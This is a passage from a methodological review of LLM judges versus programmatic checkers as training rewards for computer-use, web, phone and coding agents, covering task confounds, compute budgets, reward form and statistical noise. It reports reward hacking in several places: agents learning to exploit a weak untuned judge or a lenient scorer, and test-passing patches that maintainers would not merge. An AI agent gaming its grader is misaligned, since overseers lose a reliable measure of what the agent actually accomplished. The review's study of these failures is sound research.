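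## Whether tasks that have checkers can stand for tasks that do not

Even a perfect measure of success would apply only to the tasks tested. If each arm trains on the tasks its own reward can grade, the difference in results may come from the tasks rather than the rewards. If both arms train on tasks that have checkers, the comparison is fair, but its result may not hold for open-ended tasks, where developers most want judges.

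Most published head-to-head studies gave every arm the same tasks. Wan and colleagues used one set of OSWorld tasks for all their rewards, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* did the same with AndroidWorld. These studies kept task differences from confounding the comparison of rewards, but they covered only checkable tasks. The confound is a bigger risk for readers who compare agents across papers, for example an agent trained on OSWorld's rules and another trained with a judge on the open web.

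### When each arm trains on its own tasks

In a hypothetical study, checkers exist mainly for hard tasks, while the judge grades whatever users ask for, which is mostly easy. The researchers test each policy on 100 new tasks, mixed in the same proportions as its training tasks:

| | Judge-trained policy | Checker-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 56 of 80 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Hard tasks | 6 of 20 (30%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
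| All tasks | 62 of 100 | 43 of 100 |

The judge-trained policy appears to win by 19 points, although it is five points worse on easy tasks and on hard ones. On an even mix of the two, it would score 50% and the checker-trained policy would score 55%.

Giving both policies the same test corrects this error, but they will still have trained on different tasks, which can also affect the results. *Weblica* trained one web agent on saved copies of real websites and another on synthetic websites written by a coding agent, and rewarded both with a GPT-4o judge. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the agent trained on synthetic sites succeeded 39.2% of the time and the other 35.3%. On a shopping benchmark, the agent trained on synthetic sites did worse, at 34.2% against 35.8%, though that gap is no larger than the variation between repeats. Changing only the training tasks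 therefore moved one result by about four points, more than SeekJudge's average lead over OSWorld's rules.

A supporter of judges could object that access to more tasks is the whole point of using a judge, so a fair comparison shouldn't take it away. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that advantage could be. They collected about 281,000 web tasks from ten existing sources, but only 1,353 tasks, or half a percent, came from the two sources they describe as having concrete, verifiable answers. To make the rest gradable, they had GPT-4o write a rubric for each task, listing the facts that a successful attempt must establish. Training on this collection raised an agent's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 tasks from websites not seen in training.

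The objection is right if a developer wants to know which approach produces the better agent overall. It doesn't help estimate Δ, the effect of changing only the source of the reward. Neither web study had an arm trained on a checker, so their gains show that judged rewards can improve agents on tasks of this kind, but not how much training on a checker would have improved them on the same tasks.

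### What makes a task checkable

A program can most easily grade answers that are short and never change. AssistantBench, a benchmark for web agents, includes only questions with such answers. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves out questions that need current information, such as the cheapest flight on a certain date, and procedures that don't end in an answer.

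For tasks that change something, the checker has to read the final state. That is easy for a file on a virtual machine and much harder for a commercial app that keeps its data on a company's servers. MobileJudgeBench ran AndroidWorld's tasks on a phone image with full system access and no app store, and ran the other five benchmarks on an image with the app store but without that access.

The environment also has to stay the same. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older web benchmark, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. *Weblica* deals with this by replaying recorded web traffic, but that only works for sites that can be recorded reliably.

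Many training sets also leave out tasks that no available model could solve. *Weblica* started with tasks on about 146,000 websites and kept 15,600. It dropped tasks that had no usable recording, and it kept a recording only if an agent running on a 32-billion-parameter model had completed the task in it. During training it also favoured groups of attempts with both successes and failures. The training set therefore underrepresents the hardest tasks. *Weblica* uses a judge, so this filter is not unique to checkers.

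Two arms can learn from different attempts even if they start with the same list of tasks. *Weblica*'s judge can return a third verdict, "website failure", when a page won't load or blocks the agent, and *Weblica* discards those attempts. A checker that only reads the final state would mark them as ordinary failures. In a study comparing the two, the checker arm would learn to avoid some good actions that happened to precede a server error. To isolate the effect of the verdicts, the study would need to discard website failures from both arms.

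### How different the two kinds of task are

It would be convenient if checkable tasks were always easier, because readers could then adjust for it. MobileJudgeBench suggests otherwise. Four agents attempted tasks from six phone benchmarks, and people labelled the results. Three of the benchmarks come with programmatic checks, and the other three rely at least partly on a model:

| Benchmark | Its own way of grading | Tasks | Apps | Success according to people |
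|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Scripts that read the phone's state | 52 | 10 | 38% |
| B-MoCA | Rules | 35 | 12 | 59% |
| AndroidLab | Rules that match interface elements | 24 | 7 | 49% |
| SPA-Bench | Screenshot matching, then a model | 69 | 38 | 47% |
| A3 | A model that checks required states | 58 | 19 | 62% |
| AndroidArena | A model | 51 | 14 | 70% |

The agents succeeded in 46% of attempts on the benchmarks with programmatic checks and 58% on those without. The checkable tasks were harder, but mostly because of AndroidWorld, and the two groups' success rates overlap. The number of apps differs more consistently. None of the benchmarks with programmatic checks covers more than 12 apps, while SPA-Bench, in the other group, covers 38, so an agent trained only where checkers exist would see less variety in apps.

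Web tasks show a similar pattern. The two sources in *WebGym* with verifiable answers, BrowseComp and GAIA-Web, are among its hardest. *WebGym* defines a task as easy if its rubric has three facts or fewer, and about 80% of the full training set is easy. Tasks with more facts also take more steps. If a checker arm trained only on BrowseComp and GAIA-Web while a judge arm trained on everything, the checker arm would have longer tasks and succeed less often, so many of its groups would contain no success to learn from.

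A benchmark that uses a judge isn't necessarily open-ended or difficult. WebVoyager, a widely used web benchmark, uses a model as the judge. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that runs one Google search and opens a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks. The same agent solved 22% of the tasks on their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. It solved about half of the easy tasks there, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. A policy trained with a judge could therefore do well on WebVoyager without learning much about using websites.

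### Whether judges are as accurate without a checker to compare with

Results from checkable tasks would transfer better if judges made the same errors everywhere. MobileJudgeBench allows a rough test. The paper gives two judges' accuracy on AndroidWorld and on all 931 trajectories, and subtracting one from the other gives their accuracy on the remaining five benchmarks:

| Judge | AndroidWorld (205 trajectories) | Other five benchmarks (726) |
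|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 84.8% |

Both judges were more accurate on AndroidWorld than on the other five benchmarks, by about 2 and 4 points. Chance could explain these gaps, since their standard errors are about 2 and 2.5 points. But AndroidWorld should have been harder to judge, because both judges make more mistakes on failed attempts than on successful ones, and 62% of the AndroidWorld attempts failed, compared with 43% elsewhere. At their usual error rates, GPT-5-mini would have scored about 89% on AndroidWorld and Qwen about 84%. Something about the AndroidWorld attempts seems to make them easier to grade. This is only a hint that judges do worse where checkers are missing, because two of the other five benchmarks also have programmatic checks.

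Unclear instructions may be part of the reason. The full instruction for one task was "Start chatting in message." The agent opened a new conversation, which counted as success, but the judges rejected the attempt because it hadn't sent a message, and a person could reasonably side with either. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of trajectories before discussing their differences, so some apparent judge errors may be disagreements about what the task meant.

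Phone tasks are still fairly narrow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to score philosophical arguments, a task where no program could supply the right answer. The models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring arguments is very different from checking whether an agent booked a table, but it is closer to grading a report or a research plan, and agents increasingly do that kind of work.

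### What tests leave out of a programming task

Checkable tasks can also have parts that no checker covers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and found that none was ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average. Missing tests, poor documentation and formatting problems were about as common in the patches that passed as in those that failed, though four patches are too few to establish much.

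METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study with more suitable reviewers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches people had written. They accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

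Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue, so the tests had missed real failures as well as style problems. GPT-5's code quality was also substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, a difference that test scores don't show.

A head-to-head study that measures success with unit tests could miss differences in code quality that the tests don't check, such as readability. Training on tests doesn't reward readable code, but a judge could if its instructions mentioned readability. Maintainers might then prefer the resulting policy's code even if it passed no more tests. The software study by Shum and colleagues couldn't have detected such an advantage, and its judge probably didn't produce one, because it had learned to predict test results.

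The METR studies don't show that a judge would do better. Neither trained an agent on any reward, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to reviewers as a human developer would. Every issue also had tests, and METR points out that issues with many tests may be more clearly scoped than typical ones. Such issues can also be much smaller. The human patches in the 2026 sample averaged about 17 changed lines of code, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

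### Study designs that would help

Researchers can treat a checkable task as if it had no checker by training on a judge alone and using the checker only to find the judge's mistakes, as Wan and colleagues did with OSWorld's rules. They should also avoid using the checker when they build the judge. SeekJudge's main version doesn't fully meet this condition because its reward depended partly on rule-based labels, which wouldn't be available for a new task without a checker.

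Hiding a task's checker does not make the task open-ended. "Freeze the top row" is a precise instruction that a script can grade and a judge can easily follow. "Make this spreadsheet easier to read" would be harder for the judge, and hiding the script for a precise task does not reproduce that difficulty.

Adding a third arm would help separate the effect of the tasks from the effect of the reward. One policy would train with a checker on checkable tasks, another with a judge on the same tasks, and a third with the same judge on open-ended tasks. Comparing the two policies trained on checkable tasks would show the effect of the reward, and comparing the two trained with the judge would show the effect of the tasks. Giving all three the same open-ended test would also show whether training on checkable tasks carries over well enough that a developer doesn't need a judge, which the usual two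 arms leave open. No arm can train with a checker on tasks that have none, so the effect of the reward on open-ended tasks would still have to be extrapolated.

Extrapolating from tasks with checkers to tasks without them would be less speculative if studies grouped their test tasks by how checkable they are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) scored tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or has limited resources, and found that AI systems did much worse on messier tasks. A head-to-head study could score its tasks on similar factors and report the gap between the arms for each group. If the judge arm did better relative to the programmatic arm as tasks became harder to check, that would support using judges on tasks with no checker. The groups would need to be similarly difficult; otherwise the trend might only show which arm does better on hard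 tasks.

Most studies have too few tasks to split into groups. Wan and colleagues tested on 58, which would leave about 19 in each of three equal groups. A success rate of 30% on 19 tasks has a standard error of about ten percentage points, and most of the gaps these studies report between arms are smaller than that.

The most direct evidence would come from people grading open-ended work by both policies. This is expensive but possible. Xue and colleagues had at least two people grade each of 1,800 attempts by six agents on 300 web tasks. Even 300 tasks would give only a rough estimate of Δ. If both policies succeed about 40% of the time and their results are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about four points, so a real five-point lead could easily go undetected. Testing both policies on the same tasks should reduce the error somewhat.

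Human reviewers also miss problems. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and 5,044 by humans in the same open-source projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. Researchers who ask people to grade code may therefore need to recheck it after it has been in use for a while.

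## Unequal budgets and differences in the form of the reward

Two arms can use the same tasks and success measure but differ in how much training they received or in the kind of number the grader returned. Either difference, or chance, could produce gaps as large as the published ones.

### What an equal budget is equal in

Researchers can match two arms on training steps, rollouts, elapsed time, processor hours or money, but arms that match in one unit usually differ in another. Steps are a poor unit for comparing papers because the number of rollouts per step varies. Wan and colleagues trained their desktop agents for 75 steps of 64 rollouts each, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* trained its phone agents for up to 300 steps of 16 rollouts each. The desktop agents therefore used 4,800 rollouts, which is also the maximum for the phone agents.

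Even within one study, runs with equal numbers of training steps can use different amounts of computing. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained small vision-language models to browse live websites, with a judge supplying the reward. One experiment used the same training recipe for an agent that saw only the latest screenshot and an agent that saw the latest two. The two-screenshot agent took about 400 GPU hours instead of 240 and did worse on two of three benchmarks. If it had done slightly better than the other agent, it would have won a comparison at equal steps but might not have won one at equal GPU hours.

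A judge adds a cost for every rollout it grades, and often another for building it. *OpenWebRL* gives the clearest price for grading, about $545.50 for the 43,200 calls a typical training run made to a GPT-4.1 judge, or 1.3 cents a call. The main run also used about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 processors and collected roughly 54,000 rollouts.

To save money, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 rollouts labelled by GPT-4.1. At 1.3 cents each, those labels would cost about $160, which the small judge recovers within one run, excluding the cost of training and hosting it. The agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3% on three web benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Using Qwen3-VL-8B without fine-tuning would have avoided both the API bill and the labelling, but the agent learned to exploit that judge, and its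 test success fell well below that of the agents trained with the other two.

Unlike judges, checkers incur most of their cost at the start. In Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues paid about $1.80 per training step for a GPT-5 judge to grade up to 1,024 attempts, or 0.18 cents an attempt. They also used GPT-5 to write the checkers, at $2.21 per hundred. Judging a single group of 16 attempts at a task therefore cost 2.8 cents, while writing a checker that could grade that task indefinitely cost 2.2 cents. However, these checkers were unreviewed and the software was buggy, and an expert's time would cost far more.

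SeekJudge adds delay to each round, in which the agent acts and the environment responds. A round took 58.5 seconds on average, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly spent waiting for the judge. Wan and colleagues cut the round to 48.8 seconds and the overhead to 7.9 by letting the judge start on earlier screenshots while the environment was still carrying out later actions. Training the judge beforehand took 328 GPU hours (41 hours on eight RTX A6000s), compared with roughly 190 GPU hours on faster A100s for each agent.

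The judge in SWE-RM took more compute to build. Shum and colleagues trained it for about 20 hours on four H100 nodes, which is 640 GPU hours if each node had the usual eight GPUs. They first collected over 400,000 rollouts to obtain about 100,000 usable ones. If their batches of 64 were 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, 400,000 rollouts would have been enough for about 390 steps of agent training. The arm trained on tests alone got no equivalent extra compute.

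| System | Agent training | Cost of running the judge | Cost of building the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebRL | About 54,000 rollouts and 300 B200 hours | $545.50 for 43,200 calls | 12,500 labelled rollouts for the small judge |
| Agent World Model | Up to 96 steps of 1,024 rollouts | About $1.80 per step | $2.21 per 100 checkers |
| SeekJudge | 4,800 rollouts and about 190 A100 hours per agent | Most of a 7.9 to 18.3 second overhead per round | 328 A6000 hours |
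| SWE-RM | 16 rollouts per problem | One output token per trajectory | About 640 H100 hours and over 400,000 rollouts |

Whether an arm's budget should include building its grader depends on whether the developer has to build it. A developer who downloads a finished judge only has to run it, while one who builds a judge can divide the resources used to build it among all the agents trained with it. Wan and colleagues trained six agents on SeekJudge's main reward, so judge training comes to about 55 GPU hours per agent.

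Comparing the arms at equal elapsed time would have favoured the rules in their study. If a checker caused no delay, its arm could collect up to 109 steps' worth of rollouts in the time the SeekJudge arm took for 75, or about 90 with the faster scheduling. But on the phone tasks in *GSAR*, the rule-based checker usually took longer than the judge.

### Comparing whole curves

A comparison at one budget can also miss that one arm learns faster and the other ends higher. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) address this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which draws on more than 400,000 GPU hours of experiments and introduces a training recipe called ScaleRL. They fit an S-shaped curve to each run:

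R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the rate before training, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. Some design choices changed the ceiling, while others, such as the order of the training problems, mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted the later part well, including for one run of 100,000 GPU hours. The experiments mostly used math problems with checkable answers and did not compare checkers with judges.

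The same curve shows how the winner can depend on the budget. Suppose two arms both start at 20% and have a B of 1. The judge arm has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to its ceiling in 100 GPU hours, while the checker arm has a ceiling of 60% and needs 300 GPU hours to get halfway.

| GPU hours available | Checker arm | Judge arm, judge already built | Judge arm, after 200 hours building the judge |
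|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% (no training yet) |
| 300 | 40.0% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| 900 | 50.0% | 47.0% | 46.3% |

The judge arm leads until 500 hours and trails afterwards, so a study that stopped at 300 hours could accurately report a win for the judge. If running the judge counts against that arm's budget, the arm never leads.

Published runs show signs of such crossings. In SWE-RM, training on the judge alone produced faster early progress than training on the tests, but a weaker final result. Among Wan and colleagues' desktop agents, the rule arm improved steadily to the end of training, while the arms trained on CUAJudge and OS-Themis finished below their own step-15 scores. Those two judges would therefore have looked better against the rules in a shorter study. SeekJudge led at all five test points, but five points are too few to tell whether the rule arm would have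 caught up.

A noisy grader could slow learning or lower its ceiling. In the model of Rad and colleagues, random errors only slow learning, as long as the grader is better than chance. Consistent errors that the policy learns to exploit would lower the ceiling. More training would therefore close the gap if the errors are random, but could widen it if the policy exploits them.

### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

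With pass/fail rewards, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. For eight independent attempts that each pass with probability p, this happens with probability

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Pass rate | No signal with 8 attempts | No signal with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Real training sets produce even more groups with no signal, because their tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks are impossible for the policy and it passes the other half 20% of the time, its average pass rate is 10%, but 58% of its groups contain no signal. A graded reward rarely gives every rollout in a group the same score, so an arm that uses one can learn from nearly all its rollouts.

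Some training methods turn this difference into an unequal budget. Yang and colleagues discard every group with identical rewards and keep sampling until they have a fixed number of groups whose rewards differ, which made training more stable. At a pass rate of 10%, a pass/fail arm would need about 1.8 times as many rollouts per step as an arm whose rewards never tie. The pass/fail arm would therefore get more rollouts if the two arms were matched on steps, or fewer updates if they were matched on rollouts.

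A lenient judge also leaves fewer groups without a signal, but it does so by passing failures. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time, and the judge passes 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. It then passes 27% of all attempts, and only 8% of groups tie. Far more groups produce an update than with a perfect checker, but many of those updates only reward some failures over others.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of finer scores in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained small models with GRPO to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, and had the judge mark each rubric criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The finer marks reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. Policies trained on the finer marks did better in ten of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge,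 though many of the differences were small. But the stronger judge's marks agreed less well with those of a panel of larger models when it used the 0–10 scale. Finer scores might have a larger effect for agents that receive a single verdict per attempt, because a rubric of true/false marks already adds up to a graded score.

Finer scores can also train worse agents than pass/fail verdicts do. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains agents to predict what their environment will return after an action, then tests how well they complete tasks. In two variants, a judge compared each prediction with what happened. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent trained on pass/fail verdicts succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 13.0% for the untrained model and 3.6% for the agent trained on scores between 0 and 1. On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark,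 the agent trained on scores did slightly better than the one trained on verdicts, at 33.7% against 31.3%. The paper reports that the judge sometimes rewarded predictions that exploited it, and that pass/fail rewards were generally harder to exploit.

Small details of a graded reward can matter more than they appear to. The combined arm in Agent World Model gave 0.1 for partial completion and 1 for success, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale. If one attempt in a group of 16 earns 0.1 and the rest earn nothing, its advantage is +3.87, the same as for a reward of 1, whereas the code-only arm would have learned nothing from that group.

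The combined reward in SWE-RM has a similar extra feature, a 0.5 penalty when the agent doesn't finish. The penalty separates unfinished attempts from finished failures, which a pass/fail test result does not do, and it requires no judge. It could account for some of the combined reward's three-point lead over tests alone. An arm with tests and the penalty but no judge's score would show how much.

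### SeekJudge with different reward forms

In the most useful experiment on reward form, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on the Impress presentation tasks with either the rules or one of three versions of SeekJudge's reward. All figures are success rates in percent, measured by the rules.

| Reward | Form | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Pass/fail | 43.00 | 30.43 |
| SeekJudge | Pass/fail | 21.08 | 35.94 |
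| SeekJudge | Graded | 24.25 | 33.62 |
| SeekJudge | Graded, with step scores | 30.06 | 38.84 |

The judge leads by 5.5 points in the first two rows, which have the same reward form, so the form can't explain all of its 8.4-point lead in the main comparison. The other 2.9 points appear only with the step scores, since grading alone made the result worse than pass/fail. No arm combined the rules with a graded reward, such as the share of conditions met, so the experiment can't show whether finer scores would have helped the rules as much as the judge.

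Random variation between runs makes both findings less certain. Repeated runs in this study had a standard deviation of about two points, so the gap between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.8. The judge's lead over the rules with pass/fail rewards and the gain from adding step scores to the graded reward are each almost two standard errors. The pass/fail version of SeekJudge differs from each of the other two versions by about one standard error or less. The team also ran this experiment in the setting where SeekJudge had its largest lead over the rules, which is where good luck is most likely to have contributed.

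The form of the reward also affects how the judges compare. CUAJudge and OS-Themis gave pass/fail verdicts in training, while SeekJudge used its full graded reward. On these Impress tasks, SeekJudge led CUAJudge by 5.4 points. With pass/fail verdicts for both, the lead would have been 2.5 points.

In another variant, each step's score affected that step's own advantage as well as the trajectory's total. On the operating-system tasks, this lowered UI-TARS's test success by ten percentage points and raised Qwen's by 10.3. That domain had only 12 test tasks, so each was worth more than eight points.

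### How large a gap chance can produce

The standard error of 1.15 points on SeekJudge's 3.3-point average lead comes from the two-point standard deviation between repeated runs:

√(2 × 2.0² / 6) ≈ 1.15

The 2 is there because both arms vary, and the 6 because the average covers six settings. The Qwen results cover only three settings, so their standard error is 1.6 points, slightly more than SeekJudge's 1.5-point lead there. Most of the evidence for SeekJudge comes from UI-TARS, where it led by 5.1 points.

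Three pairs of repeated runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With so few, a gap has to reach about 3.2 standard errors to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and this one is 2.9. The gap still more likely than not reflects a real difference on these tasks, but the evidence is weaker than a ratio of 2.9 would normally suggest.

The standard error of 1.15 also leaves out the choice of test tasks. The repeated runs all used the same 58 tasks, so they can't show how much the result would change with another 58. Suppose the gap between the arms varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the three domains are weighted equally, as they are in the study, the choice of tasks would add an error of about 2.8 points and bring the total standard error to about 3.0, nearly as large as the lead. A claim about desktop work of this kind should use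 the larger figure, because the smaller one applies only to these 58 tasks.

SWE-RM has the opposite balance, with many test tasks and no reported repeats of the training runs. The combined reward beat tests alone by 54.8% to 51.8% on 500 issues, with one attempt per issue. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.548 × 0.452 / 500 + 0.518 × 0.482 / 500) ≈ 3.2 points

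which is larger than the gap. But the agents attempted the same issues and began as the same model, so they probably solved many of the same ones. Issues that both solved or both failed contribute nothing to the gap. A paired analysis looks only at the issues that one agent solved and the other didn't, and its error depends on how many there were:

| Issues solved by only one agent | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
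|---|---|---|
| 249 (about what independence would give) | 3.2 points | 0.9 |
| 75 | 1.7 points | 1.7 |
| 35 | 1.2 points | 2.6 |

The same 15-issue lead could therefore be unremarkable or fairly strong evidence. A list of the issues each agent solved would settle this without extra computing. However, pairing removes only the noise that comes from the choice of issues. A second training run of the same arm might have scored two points higher or lower, as in the desktop study, and analyzing a single run can't reveal that.

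Smaller benchmarks provide less data to analyse. On Terminal Bench, the SWE-RM judge led the tests by 1.3 points. The scores are consistent with a benchmark of 80 tasks, and if that is the size, the lead is a single task.

### Which checkpoint to report

Researchers usually save several versions of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and test each one. Reporting the best result on the test tasks favours lucky checkpoints. If a policy isn't changing and its five test scores vary independently with a standard deviation of two points, the best will be about 2.3 points above the true level on average. This has little effect on a comparison if both arms have equally noisy scores and equally many checkpoints. But if one arm's scores have a standard deviation of three points and the other's have one of one point, the first gets an advantage of about 2.3 points from selection alone.

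Judge arms may well be noisier, because their performance can rise and then fall as the policy starts exploiting the judge. In the phone study, the GPT-5.2 arm scored two points higher at its best checkpoint than at its last, while the rule arm scored the same at both. The rubric study by Zhang and colleagues reports only the best validation checkpoint for its largest policy. For that policy, the results with true/false and 0–10 marks differ by 0.4 to 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, which is small enough for the choice of checkpoint to matter.

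Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging all five checkpoints, but an average favors arms that learn early. For example, an arm that scored 28, 29, 30, 30 and 30 would average 29.4, while an arm that scored 22, 25, 28, 31 and 34 would average 28.0 despite finishing four points higher. SeekJudge also led at the last checkpoint, so averaging didn't create its win, but it could have changed the margin. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of validation tasks would avoid both problems.

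### Training on a reward that contains no information

An agent can improve during reinforcement learning for reasons other than the accuracy of its reward. It may learn to format its actions properly, or repeat more often what it already did best. A no-information control measures this improvement by training another copy of the model, with the same data and budget, on a reward that carries no information about success.

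*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* includes a control arm that earned reward only for using the right format. It reached 15.1% on ALFWorld, up from 13.0% before training, and 32.2% on τ²-bench, up from 31.9%. The paper's main method, which scored predictions by their similarity to the real outcome, reached 32.6% and 38.8%, so very little of its gain came from formatting or extra practice. The agent trained on a judge's pass/fail verdicts reached 14.5% on ALFWorld, no better than the format-only arm, so its slight improvement may not have come from the verdicts.

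Control rewards don't always produce gains so close to zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 points, random rewards by 21.4 and format-only rewards by 13.8. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

The paper attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Random rewards shouldn't favour any behaviour on average, but in practice clipping favoured whatever the model already tended to do. Qwen often reasoned by writing out Python code, which happened to work well for it, and training on random rewards made it do so more often.

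*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation, that random rewards may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall answers it already had. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest exactly in more than half of cases, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

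The SeekJudge, SWE-RM, Agent World Model and OpenWebRL studies all trained Qwen models, and none reports an arm with a random reward. A clear gap between a judge arm and a checker arm is still informative, since both would share any gain from practice alone, but a tie is harder to interpret. In SWE-RM, agents trained on the judge and on the tests scored similarly on four additional benchmarks, while one trained on a poorly calibrated judge did much worse, so the reward clearly made a difference. In Agent World Model, the smallest agents trained on the judge alone and on code alone both scored close to the untrained model on most measures. The two rewards may have been about equally good, or neither may have taught the agent much.

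A suitable control is to shuffle each group's rewards among its attempts before the update. The shuffled arm would have the same reward form and would start with the same average reward and share of tied groups, but its rewards would no longer indicate which attempts the grader preferred. Running this control for both the checker and the judge would show how much each arm gained from its grader's verdicts.

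## Overlap between the judge's training data and the test tasks

A judge trained on the test tasks, or on material close to them, can give its arm an advantage that the checker arm doesn't get. Because the judge scores only attempts at training tasks, any information it carries about the test tasks has to reach the policy through the behavior it rewards.

In the spreadsheet example, a judge trained on the test script's past verdicts might give an agent a lower score for saving a correct file under a new name. The policy would then learn to keep the original name, a habit that training with other judges would not be expected to produce.

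A judge can overlap with the test in five ways:

| What the judge shares with the test | What it can pick up | Likely effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks themselves | Which results the benchmark accepts for each task | Favours the judge arm, and makes the judge look more accurate than it would be on new tasks |
| Websites, applications or code repositories | Local conventions, such as what a completed order looks like | Favours the judge arm on familiar sites |
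| Labels from the checker that scores the test | The checker's general habits, including its mistakes | Favours this judge over judges without such labels, and brings the judge and checker arms closer together |
| Settings chosen on the test benchmark | A prompt, threshold or data mix that happens to suit it | Favours whichever arm the researchers tuned, usually the judge's |
| A model family, shared with the policy or the model that wrote the tasks | A similar style, or the same reading of unclear instructions | Favours the related policy if a judge scores the test, with little direct effect if a checker does |

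Whether the judge and the policy come from the same model family matters less in training than in testing. All the attempts in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so a judge that adds the same bonus to every score doesn't change the advantages. The bonus matters only if it varies between attempts, for example because some sound more like the judge's own writing. If the same model writes the tasks, writes the checkers, and judges the attempts, as GPT-5 did in Agent World Model, the judge and the checker may also reflect the same misreading of a task.

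### SeekJudge's calibrator

In Wan and colleagues' study, none of the 10,905 tasks behind the judge's training data has the same goal as a task in OSWorld, the test benchmark, but the applications overlap. Google Chrome, one of the three test domains, was the most common named application in the training data, with 1,569 tasks. However, SeekJudge's average lead over the rules was about the same on Chrome (4.8 points) as on Impress (4.6), so familiarity with Chrome doesn't seem to have been decisive.

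The calibrator, the small model that turns SeekJudge's scores into a reward, is harder to defend because it may have been trained on attempts at the test tasks. The paper says its rule-labelled training attempts ranged "over the tasks of the three domains", but doesn't specify whether that means the 59 training tasks or all 117 tasks, including the 58 used for testing.

The calibrator could not have memorised much about individual tasks in either case. It consists of 200 very shallow decision trees whose only inputs are five of SeekJudge's scores, with no task identifier, and a better score on any of the five can never lower the reward. It could still learn from the training tasks alone how OSWorld's scripts in these domains tend to treat doubtful cases.

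That knowledge is unlikely to explain SeekJudge's win over the rules, because the rule arm trained directly on the rules' verdicts. It is a bigger problem for the comparison with CUAJudge and OS-Themis, which supplied uncalibrated pass/fail verdicts. A calibrator might have corrected some of OS-Themis's strictness. A single pass/fail verdict leaves little to calibrate, but the researchers could have run each judge several times per attempt and fitted a calibrator to the share of passes.

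Wan and colleagues answer this objection with a control run on Impress that used a calibrator fitted on three existing collections instead. In that run, the agent's lead over the rules was 6.1 points, a little more than two standard errors. Its score was 2.3 points lower than with the original calibrator, a difference that could easily be chance.

This control is weaker than it looks, because the replacement calibrator was also trained on OSWorld's rule labels. One of the three collections was OmniGUIRewardBench. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assembled it from 1,409 trajectories on five benchmarks, including OSWorld, and took the labels from the benchmarks' own rules. Some of the trajectories came from UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the two models that Wan and colleagues trained. The collection was designed for broad task coverage, so it may include attempts at the Impress test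 tasks.

A separate check by Wan and colleagues points to a better control. They fitted the calibrator on different collections and measured how well the resulting verdicts matched the labels in each one. The figures are F1 scores:

| Calibrator fitted on | Lù and colleagues' web attempts (human labels) | Wan and colleagues' hard cases (human labels) | OmniGUIRewardBench (rule labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
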